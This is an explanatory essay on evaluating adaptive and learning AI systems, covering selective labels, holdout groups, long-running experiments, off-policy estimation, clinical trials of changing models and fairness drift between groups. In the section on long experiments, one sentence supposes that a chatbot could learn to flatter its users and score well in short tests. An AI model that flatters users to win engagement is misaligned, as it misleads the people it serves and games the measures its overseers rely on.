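A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, child welfare and content moderation. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026),

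Y = Z × Y*,

where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if the decision allows anyone to see it and 0 if not, and Y is what the records contain. If Y* is 1 for a default, a recorded 0 can mean either that the borrower repaid or that the bank never made the loan.

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. Based on the bank's records, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 43%, if they all would have defaulted. The same uncertainty affects any measure of a model's accuracy across all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that such measures can't be determined without further assumptions.

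One common approach is to learn from approved loans how applicants' details relate to default, then extrapolate to rejected applicants. This fails if loan officers used information that isn't in the file, such as how an applicant behaved at an interview. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the file is complete. For example, if the bank has never lent to people without a credit history, reweighting its approved loans can't show whether those people would have repaid. Such feedback loops can also widen gaps between groups, because the bank collects the least evidence about the people it rejects most often.

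Recommender systems have a milder version of the problem, since users mostly click on what the system shows them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), an influential simulation study by Chaney and colleagues, found that training on such clicks made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in the benefit they got from their choices. *T-RECS* (2021) describes a replication set-up that isolates the effect of this feedback loop by comparing a recommender trained once with one retrained repeatedly.

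Later work weakened the finding. Chaney and colleagues measured how many items pairs of similar users had in common, but they chose the pairs using the recommender's own estimates of users' tastes, which change at every retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) ran a largely identical simulation but paired users by their true, fixed tastes. With that pairing, the results were very different and no longer suggested that every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would. These are all simulations, so they show that a loop can narrow what people consume, but not how much it does so on a real platform.

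### Recording treatments and adjusting for them

At a minimum, a hospital can record who saw each alert, what they did and when. Researchers at Mount Sinai recommend tracking every patient affected by a prediction. Such a log shows which outcomes treatment may have changed, but not what would have happened without the treatment.

Judging the alert only on flagged patients whom staff left untreated is reliable only if those patients are typical of everyone flagged. Suppose that next year staff treat 90 of the 120 flagged patients. If the other 30 are typical, 20 of them deteriorate, which gives the correct precision of 67%. But staff will probably leave patients untreated because they look well. If only 10 of the 30 deteriorate for that reason, the same calculation gives 33%.

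Causal adjustment is meant to correct for this by comparing treated and untreated patients with similar records, or by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble many treated ones. It assumes that the records contain every reason for treatment that is also related to risk, and that some patients of every kind go untreated. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that the choice of what to monitor, such as risk without treatment, determines which data the hospital can use and which assumptions it needs.

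*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* shows that tests for a decline in performance can remain valid despite selection bias, as long as the bias stays constant over time. If staff always leave the same sort of patient untreated, the performance estimate is off by about the same amount each month, so a change in the estimate still indicates a change in the model's performance. This assumption fails if staff come to trust the alert more. Once they treat everyone it flags, there are no untreated flagged patients left for comparison.

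Staff's recorded responses can also mislead. In one study of a sepsis warning system, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or shifts are better staffed.

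Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. The cancer centre could learn from such a model that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours. The model ideally needs data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it depends on the same assumption that nothing important is missing.

### Small random exceptions

Making exceptions at random removes the need to guess why staff treated one patient and not another. The bank could approve 40 of its 400 rejected applicants at random. If 8 of them default, the estimated default rate is 20% among rejected applicants and 11% among all applicants. The 95% margin of error on the overall rate is about 5 points, so the range narrows from 3–43% to 6–16%. A tutor could occasionally set a fractions question for pupils it has rated as having mastered fractions, and a recommender could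 show a few items at random.

The equivalent for a medical risk score is a holdout group of randomly chosen patients whose doctors don't see the score. These patients still get ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk without the score, not the risk without any treatment. The hospital retrains the score only on this group.

The group should be neither too small nor too large. With N patients in total and n in the group, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

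cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without the score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n cases. Suppose a health system has 10,000 patients and 10% deteriorate without the score. With it, the rate is 6% plus 4/n, since a score trained on few cases is less useful.

| Holdout group | Rate with the score | Total deteriorations |
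|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.0% | 804 |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 676 |
| 4,000 | 6.1% | 766 |

The best holdout size here is 1,000. Under their assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the excess cost of a well-chosen holdout strategy over always knowing the true risks grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the hospital instead retrains the score on treated patients or never updates it, the excess grows at least in proportion to N. The advantage of a holdout group is therefore greatest in large populations. The proof requires that the true risks drift and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. The cost formula also assumes that doctors treat holdout patients the same way however many there are. This may not hold, because doctors who have learned from the score which patients to worry about may apply that knowledge to the holdout group.

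The same group can show whether the score helps patients, which accuracy can't. Both van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. prefer to randomise whole teams or hospitals for that purpose.

### When withholding an alert is unethical

Patients in a holdout group lose the benefit of the score, and in the example about 36 of the 1,000 deteriorate but would have been fine with it. The bank's exceptions instead give applicants loans they would not otherwise get, although a loan may hurt someone who can't repay it.

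Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two real systems. One is SPARRA, which estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors can see the scores but consider many other things too, so withholding some scores would probably do little immediate harm, and Chislett and colleagues think a holdout group is defensible there. SPARRA's influence on its own data is a practical problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that doctors could already see the third version's scores when researchers developed the fourth.

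The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may then have little time to save a life. Chislett and colleagues call withholding these alerts a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are too vulnerable to consent freely. They are right about alerts that work, but a randomised trial is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the alerts work, since patients without them may lose nothing. Chislett and colleagues accept that this uncertainty can exist when a hospital first introduces a model.

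Asking for consent doesn't resolve the milder cases either. As with audit samples, it skews who takes part, so the retrained score may be less accurate for patients who don't. Choosing patients at random without asking them avoids that bias but overrides their right to decide, and may damage trust in the health service if people find out. Randomising by hospital at least gives everyone at the same hospital the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

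Withholding a score is often most dangerous in the same cases where an inaccurate score is most dangerous. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that if a hospital cannot leave even one patient without a score, it has to accept a less accurate score for everyone. For a proven sepsis alert, that means relying on causal adjustment and its assumptions, and being slow to retrain on patients the alert has already helped.

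## Experiments and log-based estimates for systems that keep changing

A randomised experiment can show whether adaptation helps users, but the company first has to decide which versions to compare. Suppose pupils are randomly assigned in September to either an adaptive fractions tutor or the launch version, which stays fixed. In June, 66% of the adaptive group and 60% of the fixed group pass an unaided test, so adaptation has added 6 percentage points to the pass rate over the year. The latest update may still have been a mistake, because the version before it might have reached 68%.

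| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Adaptive tutor against the locked launch version, from the first day | What has adaptation added since launch? |
| New version against the one it would replace | Should the company release this update? |
| Adaptation on against adaptation off, among existing users | What would pupils lose if adaptation stopped now? |

For the last comparison, the company draws a holdout group from its existing users and switches adaptation off for them, specifying which part it switches off. If it freezes a pupil's record but still gives her hints from a model retrained each month on everyone's ratings, the comparison measures only the value of the record. Existing users also keep what they have already gained. A pupil who loses the adaptive tutor in January still knows the fractions she learned in the autumn, so the gap in June will probably be smaller than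 6 points. The company would need a classroom trial to find out whether pupils learn more with the tutor than without it, because none of these comparisons tests that.

### From week one to month six

Companies usually run short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, puts the typical experiment at three days to three months. A tutor that adapts to each pupil would show almost no benefit in a three-day test, because its records would be nearly empty.

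Effects can also shrink as a feature loses its novelty, which *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) treats as one of the main ways users' responses change during an experiment. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest test in which badges raised daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. Other effects grow. When the music service Pandora varied how many adverts it played, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

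A few effects change sign over time. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than the holdout group. Facebook switched off some quality filters, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more content after a month but were less active than others after two years. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users might do well in a short test for similar reasons.

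The workshop's experts think such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. That is somewhat reassuring about two months but is little evidence about six, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large and reserve long tests for their most important changes, so the long tests on record aren't typical. There is even less reason to assume that the first two weeks are representative when a system keeps learning.

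A long-running holdout measures the later effect directly. If 5,000 of 100,000 pupils keep the launch version for a year and about 60% pass the test, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 1.4 points. The company should compare everyone it originally assigned, including pupils who have stopped using the tutor. Otherwise, an adaptive version that drives weak pupils away will seem to improve results. Engineers must keep the old version running for the holdout, and if adaptation raises the pass rate by 6 points, about 300 more pupils fail. The workshop still concluded that no other method replaces a well-run long experiment.

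### Staggered starts

By month six, the tutor has a longer record of each pupil, and the company has released several new versions. If every school started in September, nobody can tell whether the longer records or the new versions caused a growing benefit. Randomly assigning start dates separates the two effects. The table shows the gain over holdout schools, in points, under two simple explanations.

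| Schools | October | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in September, either explanation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Started in November, if only time in use matters | – | 1 | 3 |
| Started in November, if only the version matters | – | 3 | 5 |

Results from the schools that started in September would look the same whether longer use or newer versions caused them, but adding the schools that started in November makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart. If both matter, comparing the two groups on the same date shows the effect of longer use, and comparing them after the same number of months of use shows the effect of newer versions.

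Medical researchers use a similar design, the stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts without the tool and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. They have traditionally analysed it as if the effect appeared immediately and stayed constant. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends allowing the effect to vary with time in use unless there is compelling evidence that it is immediate. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, show that assuming the effect depends on the date when it actually depends on time in use, or the reverse, can even give an estimate with the wrong sign. Their study considers only one of these timescales at a time, while an adaptive tutor probably changes on both.

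The usual stepped-wedge design also leaves no comparison group once the last site has started. For an adaptive system, it is better to keep a few schools on the launch version throughout. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the average effect over a period and the effect at one point, and the report should state which it gives. For the September schools, the effect averages 3 points across the three measurements but is 5 points in February.

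### When both groups train the same model

Random assignment doesn't keep two groups separate if both supply data to the same model. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by how likely people are to finish them and how long they will watch. A new version gives more weight to watch time, so it recommends more long videos. The platform then retrains its prediction models on data from both groups. The control group's recommendations now depend on viewing that the new version caused, so its results no longer show how the old system would perform alone.

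In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They want an experiment to preserve the feedback loop between each algorithm and its own users, because that loop will exist after launch, and to break the loop between the two competing algorithms.

The bias can reverse a result. Suppose the current tutor always gives the hint with the best record, and a new version sometimes tries untested hints. Before either learns anything, the current version has a success rate of 60% and the new one 57%. Training on a full set of the new version's data adds 10 points to either version's success rate, while training on a full set of the current version's data adds only 2. A simple case of Brennan and colleagues' model gives these success rates.

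| Design | Current version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same version (the truth) | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Half get each, with shared training data | 66% | 63% | −3 |
| Half get each, with separate training data | 61% | 62% | +1 |
| Clusters get each, with shared training data | 62.8% | 66.2% | +3.4 |

When the two versions share data, both learn from an even mixture and gain 6 points. The current version benefits from the untested hints without the losses that come from trying them, so the company would reject an update that would have helped.

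Training each version only on its own users' data stops one version from benefiting from the other's data, but each then learns from half as many pupils. In this example, halving the data halves the benefit, which hurts the new version more because it depends more on learning. Unequal groups make the problem worse, since a version tested on 5% of users learns from only 5% of the data. A company can avoid the imbalance between groups by giving another 5% the current version, trained only on their data, and leaving the remaining 90% out of the comparison.

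Clustered assignment gives the same version to whole groups of similar users, such as schools or countries. The last row of the table assumes that 80% of the data relevant to a pupil come from the pupil's own cluster. If data from either version help both versions equally, as in this example, clustering has less bias than separate training data whenever that share is above half. But clustering is less precise, because pupils at the same school resemble each other, so twenty schools provide much less evidence than thousands of independently assigned pupils.

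In the worst cases in Brennan and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. In their main simulation, with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three designs they tested reduced the bias, but clustering reduced it least. The best design split the items as well as the users, so each algorithm could recommend only its own half. That works for a large video catalogue but not for a tutor with few hints. Clustering did avoid the new errors that come from giving each algorithm less data or fewer items. The ranking depended on the algorithms and settings, so a company should simulate its own case before it chooses a design.

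Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias on a large commercial recommender system. In that test, some countries got an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Engagement with recent content rose more in control countries where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. This suggests that data leaked between clusters, but it is a correlation across countries and can't show how much bias the clustering removed.

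Si proposes pooling the data and reweighting them for each version. If 75% of the records about long videos in an evenly split test come from the new version's users, each such record counts 1.5 times in training the new version's model and 0.5 times in training the old version's. Each model then trains on the mix of data that its own version would have produced. The method wastes less data than separate training, but Brennan and colleagues point out that the probabilities it needs may be hard to estimate.

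Comparing an adaptive system with a locked one involves less contamination, since the locked version doesn't learn. The company should still keep the holdout group's data out of training, or the adaptive version will partly learn from users it doesn't serve.

### Estimating a new rule from old decisions

In off-policy evaluation, a company uses its logged propensities to estimate how a different rule would have done, without running an experiment.

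Suppose a tutor served 1,000 students, half of them weak and half strong, and chose hints partly at random.

| | Students | Got hint B | Propensity | Succeeded with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 500 | 50 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Strong | 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 200 |

Hint B's raw success rate is 220 out of 300, or 73%. That overstates how well it would do if everyone received it, because strong students got it five times as often. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each success by the probability that the student would get B:

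estimated success rate = (20 / 0.1 + 200 / 0.5) / 1,000 = (200 + 400) / 1,000 = 60%

Each weak student who got hint B counts as ten weak students, and each strong student who got it counts as two. To evaluate a new rule that also chooses at random, the company multiplies each term by the new rule's probability of choosing that hint.

The estimate is noisy, with a 95% margin of about 10 points. The doubly robust estimator can reduce this by adding a model that predicts each student's chance of success with B. It starts from the prediction, m, and uses the students who got B to correct it:

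score = m + (1 if the student got B, otherwise 0) × (outcome − m) / propensity

Here the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the estimate is the average score. Suppose the model predicts success for 50% of weak students and 80% of strong ones, so its overall prediction is 65%. Among the 50 weak students who got B, the model predicted 25 successes, but there were 20. Dividing the shortfall of 5 by the propensity of 0.1 gives 50, which is 5% of the total number of students. Subtracting 5 percentage points from 65% gives an estimate of 60%.

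*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the estimate is accurate if either the outcome model or the model of past choices is good. In the example, a model that correctly predicted 40% and 80% would have no errors to correct on average, so the estimate would be 60% even with the wrong propensities. If the model instead predicts 50% for weak students and the company also wrongly believes their propensity was 0.2, the estimate is 62.5%. A system that logs its true propensities already meets one of the two conditions, so a better outcome model mainly improves precision. In the example, an accurate model would reduce the margin from about 10 points to 7.

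Neither method works well for actions that the system rarely tried. If the propensity for weak students were 0.01, about five of them would get B, and each would stand for 100 weak students. One extra success would raise the estimate for all 1,000 students by 10 percentage points. If weak students never got B, the company could say only that the overall success rate lies between 40% and 90%, unless it trusted a model to estimate how weak students would do with B.

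Weighting single decisions also fails when one action changes the user's later state. Hint B might give away the answer, so students succeed on today's question but learn less. The 60% figure is correct only if half the students are strong, as they were under the old rule. If constant use of B left only a quarter of all students strong, the success rate would fall to 50%.

In principle, the company can weight whole sequences of decisions by multiplying their propensities. But if a new rule requires one particular choice at each of ten questions, and the old rule made that choice half the time, only about one student in 1,000 will have received all ten choices. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, recommend this kind of weighting for hospital alerts that change a patient's later condition, but warn against it when almost no flagged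 patients go untreated. When the logs contain so few relevant cases, the company or hospital needs an experiment that follows people long enough to see the later effects.

### Data from a rule that favours apparent winners

An AI tutor that learns which hints work usually gives the hint that has done best so far more often. This helps pupils during the experiment but biases the ordinary average of a hint's results. For example, the tutor might try a hint that works half the time on one pupil, drop it if that pupil fails, and try it on a second pupil if the first succeeds.

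| First pupil | Second pupil | Probability | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | – | 1/2 | 0% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 1/4 | 50% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1/4 | 100% |

The recorded rate averages 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Early bad luck stays in the record because the tutor stops collecting the data that would correct it, while later results tend to cancel early good luck.

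*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows the same bias in a larger experiment with two equally good options. In the first stage, half the participants get each option. In the second, 90% get whichever is ahead. Inverse-propensity weighting removes the bias, but ordinary confidence intervals still fail. An option that is ahead after the first stage gets plenty of data and a precise estimate, while one that is behind gets a noisy estimate because it receives only 10% of the later participants, each counted ten times. Large errors are therefore more common than under the bell curve that ordinary intervals assume.

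Their correction gives less weight to periods when the option was unlikely to be chosen. It takes the doubly robust score at each step t and calculates

estimate = sum of (hₜ × scoreₜ) / sum of hₜ

The simplest choice is to make the weight hₜ proportional to the square root of the propensity. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the propensity, so with these weights every step adds about the same amount of variance, whichever option is leading. In the two-stage experiment, a second-stage participant who gets the trailing option would otherwise count five times as much as a first-stage participant. The square-root weights reduce that to about 2.2 times.

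A more elaborate set of weights gave narrower intervals. In simulations with three options and up to 100,000 participants, intervals from both sets of weights contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the raw averages missed it far too often when the options were equally or almost equally good.

The correction requires known propensities that don't fall towards zero too quickly, and a sample size fixed in advance. A team that wants to be able to stop at any time can use confidence sequences instead. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) develops intervals for a related quantity, the improvement from a better assignment rule over a baseline such as giving everyone the control.

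Hadad and colleagues assume a stable population and options whose effects don't change, which is a more serious limit for an adaptive product. Their method allows the rule for choosing hints to adapt, but not the hints themselves. If the company retrains the hint model in March, hint B becomes a different treatment, and the company should analyse the data from before and after the retraining separately. It can also set aside a fixed share of pupils, say 10%, and always choose their hints with equal probability. For that group, the ordinary average and confidence interval work within one version of the model.

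### Clinical trials of systems that keep changing

A medical trial normally tests one fixed treatment. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that AI systems that learn after deployment undermine this assumption, and Fosset and colleagues consider conventional trials ill-suited to them, partly because a model may be out of date by the time the trial ends. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to care with or without an AI system over the same months, the comparison is fair even if the system changes every week, so these concerns do not rule out randomisation. But it is hard to know what the result applies to. Suppose the first version prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients, and a second version, introduced halfway through, prevents 6. The trial will report about 4, which is wrong for both versions.

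In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose letting the model change during a trial and testing the whole system, including the model, the people using it, the interface and the process that updates it. They call this "dynamic deployment", in which training, use and monitoring continue together, and contrast it with the usual "linear" practice of freezing a model before deployment. The hospital tracks outcomes such as readmissions within 30 days and the time doctors spend on each note, and feeds the results back into the system, which it could do by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or training staff to use it better.

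This has clear advantages for language models, whose results depend heavily on how people use them. A trial of the whole arrangement would count a benefit from better staff training, which a test of the model alone would miss. Rosenthal and colleagues also suggest that regulators wouldn't need entirely new rules, because early cancer drug trials have used adaptive designs for more than thirty years. In one such design, researchers update a statistical model with each patient's reaction and use it to adjust the next patient's dose.

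The precedent is weaker than they suggest. Those trials vary the dose of a fixed drug, using a learning rule the researchers write down before they start. A hospital that retrains a language model on its doctors' feedback can specify the procedure in advance but not the model that will result. Another hospital following the same procedure would get a different model, so a successful trial is evidence for the procedure and only indirectly for any model it produces.

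Dynamic deployment can run with or without a control group, though the version without one is much less convincing. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that there is no need to separate the effects of a system's parts as long as its overall performance can be observed. But if a hospital's readmissions fall after an update, the cause may be a milder winter or a new discharge policy, and the hospital would be wrong to train the system as if the update had worked.

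Updating a system during a trial also raises an ethical concern. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the update may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh its benefits in surgical robots and in systems that act without human supervision. They also expect less benefit for predictable tasks such as reading images.

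Some researchers instead prefer to keep the system fixed during a trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* recommends that a trial of image-reading software across several regions freeze one version, record it, and use it everywhere with the same decision threshold. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether results differed because of the region or the software. *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* describes a planned trial of an AI exercise coach that would keep the coach's model and instructions fixed and log every change to the surrounding app.

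Researchers can't always freeze the software. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of medical trials. Half of the trials used off-the-shelf products, which the supplier may update without notice, and only 17 of the 74 reports fully identified the version. Many trials may therefore have tested a changing system without their readers, or even the researchers, knowing.

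Fosset and colleagues suggest a compromise for predictive models that change in distinct versions. Their trial would treat each version as a separate arm, adding new versions as they appear and retiring old ones. Assigning patients to the old and new versions at the same time keeps seasonal differences from being mistaken for effects of the update. If everyone has to switch at once, the researchers should decide beforehand how the analysis will handle the update. They can then estimate what would have happened under the old version, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the statistical model they use.

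A trial that tests each version in a separate arm needs about 900 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 15%. If it enrols 200 patients a month and divides them equally between two arms, testing one version takes nine months. A hospital that updates its system monthly can't test every update this way. It can instead randomise patients, or whole wards, between the adaptive programme and care without it, and report results by period as well as overall. Each update still needs a quicker test before it reaches patients.

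*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows how such a test can work for an AI that analyses trial data. Its developers freeze each proposed update, which can come from the AI itself, then run it on newly simulated data in which the treatment has no real effect and check how often it wrongly finds an effect. The method needs realistic simulated data, which are much easier to produce for a statistical analysis than for a doctor's response to an alert.

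## Checking fairness between groups over time

An average can hide a decline that affects only some users. Suppose an AI tutor marks 90% of pupils' answers correctly at launch and 91% a year later. Among the 5% of pupils still learning English, accuracy has fallen from 88% to 78%, but the overall figure has risen because accuracy for everyone else went from 90.1% to 91.7%.

A system that serves different groups about equally well at launch can later serve some worse than others, even if no one intends it. This can happen because a system that adapts to its users learns most from the largest group, or because circumstances change for one group but not another. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift, meaning that performance changes differently across groups over time. Moving a system to a new place can have a similar effect.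 A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses healthcare examples to show that a model fair in one hospital may not be fair in another.

### What to measure for each group

| Measure | How to calculate it for each group | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers marked correctly | 2.1 points at launch, 13.7 a year later |
| Error rates | Share of right answers marked wrong, and of wrong answers marked right | Needs separate counts |
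| Benefit from adaptation | Current version's accuracy minus the reference copy's, on the same answers | 11.6 points |

The tutor can be equally accurate for two groups even if its errors are mostly rejected right answers in one group and accepted wrong answers in the other. These errors do different harm, so they should be counted separately. In medicine, according to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, fairness most often means equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in every group, or equalised odds, which also requires the same specificity. Another common standard, demographic parity, requires the same rate of positive decisions, such as granted loans, in every group, regardless of the outcomes.

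The benefit figure is based on the assumption that the reference copy, the unchanged launch version, still scores 88% for pupils learning English and 90.1% for the rest. If so, adaptation has raised the score by 1.6 points for most pupils and lowered it by 10 points for those learning English. To find out whether adaptation helps each group learn, the company needs a holdout group, but small groups are a problem there too. If 5,000 of 100,000 pupils keep the launch version, only about 250 of them are learning English. When the company compares test pass rates between pupils with the launch version and pupils with the adapted one, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points for pupils learning English, compared with 1.4 for all pupils.

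### How many cases a small group needs

If the company grades 1,000 random answers at launch and another 1,000 a year later, about 50 in each sample come from pupils learning English. The standard error of the change in their accuracy is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 50 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.074,

so the 10-point fall is only about 1.3 standard errors. An ordinary test at the 5% level needs 1.96, and would miss a fall of this size roughly three times in four. With 300 graded answers from the group in each period, the standard error is 0.030 and the fall is about 3.3 standard errors. The test would then catch it about nine times in ten.

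Random sampling would take 6,000 graded answers per period to supply those 300. Oversampling the small group takes much less grading, for example 300 answers from pupils learning English and 400 from everyone else. Weighting the small group back down to 5% gives an overall margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the 400 other answers are still enough for a useful average.

The company could also pool answers over time. At 50 answers a month, it would have 300 after six months, but by then it may have released several versions. Pooling also dilutes recent changes. If accuracy was 88% for four months and 78% for the last two, the pooled figure is 84.7%. Running the reference copy on the same questions makes a small sample more informative. Suppose that on 12% of questions the current version is wrong and the reference copy is right, and on 2% the reverse is true. The net loss is again 10 points,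 but with 50 questions it is now about 2 standard errors.

Testing many groups raises the number of false alarms, just as testing every day does. If the company divides the 5% false-alarm rate among 20 groups to prevent this, it needs about 410 cases from the small group in each period, instead of 220, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point fall. It makes sense to name a few priority groups before launch and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason to test that group again on new data.

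Some groups will still have too few cases to support a conclusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests adapted to group size, with a "no-power zone" for these groups. If a group has 50 answers in each period, its accuracy would have to fall from 88% to about 65% for the tutor's company to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The company should report that it can't tell whether the group is worse off, rather than that it found no gap.

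Very small groups can also produce large gaps by chance, particularly when an analyst reports the difference between the groups with the best and worst results. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested models on data from the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. The test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model had an error-rate gap of 1.000, the largest possible, which fell to 0.296 when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people.

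### Ten years of surgical risk predictions

In the largest direct study of fairness drift covered here, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 for groups defined by patients' self-reported race and sex. They compared the original models with versions that they updated whenever ADWIN, the adjustable-window drift detector, detected that predicted risks no longer matched outcomes for patients as a whole. This led to two updates for the death model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission, all of which adjusted the predicted risks without rebuilding the models.

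At the start, accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher for women than for men. Without updates, this gap widened for all three outcomes. Updating brought it back to near its original size for readmission, limited its growth for deaths and had no effect for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also became less accurate over time for both Black and White patients, especially for Black patients. Updating helped both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

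The calibration results show why the gap between groups can mislead on its own. The original pneumonia model's predicted risks became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women, so the gap narrowed. Updating the model improved its predictions more for men, which left a wider gap in later years than not updating. A hospital that judged the update only by this gap would have rejected it, even though the update corrected a real decline in accuracy.

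Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Even with 1.7 million operations, they could compare only Black and White patients by race. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had 11,396 operations after 2013, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that would be about three deaths a quarter, far too few to track a model's sensitivity.

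In a smaller study of full retraining, *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used four datasets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted which weeks carried a high risk of severe high blood sugar. They conclude that retraining on only the latest batch of patients consistently widened gaps between groups, but their averages are less consistent. Compared with retraining on all past data, the average gap in sensitivity was larger between groups defined by age, family income and caregivers' education, but smaller between the sexes (0.13 against 0.16).

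Bilionis and colleagues also counted how often a retrained model reversed its prediction for the same person. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones. With so few participants, that difference is only a few people. The researchers then let the system decline to predict when a case looked unlike its training data. It declined often for 8.4% of lower-income participants and 5.3% of higher-income ones. Refusals can raise measured accuracy while one group gets less use from the system, so they belong in any measure of benefit.

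### Users who leave disappear from the data

People who get poor results from a product may stop using it, and their cases then drop out of both the test data and the training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple model for each group:

users next month = users this month × share who stay + new users

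Groups with higher error rates keep a smaller share of their users. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users a month. The system makes errors on 10% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's, and each month 10% of the first group's users and 20% of the second's leave. In the first month the groups are the same size and overall accuracy is 85%. Eventually the first group levels off at 10,000 users and the second at 5,000, which raises overall accuracy to 86.7% even though the system is no more accurate for either group. When the company next retrains the system, the second group will supply a third of the data instead of half, which may make the system's results for that group even worse.

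Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even if both groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy. In their simulation, chance differences gave one group slightly less data, retraining favoured the other group, and on most runs the neglected group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. They prevented the drop with a training method that ignores cases the model already handles well and gives extra weight to those with the largest errors. The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group.

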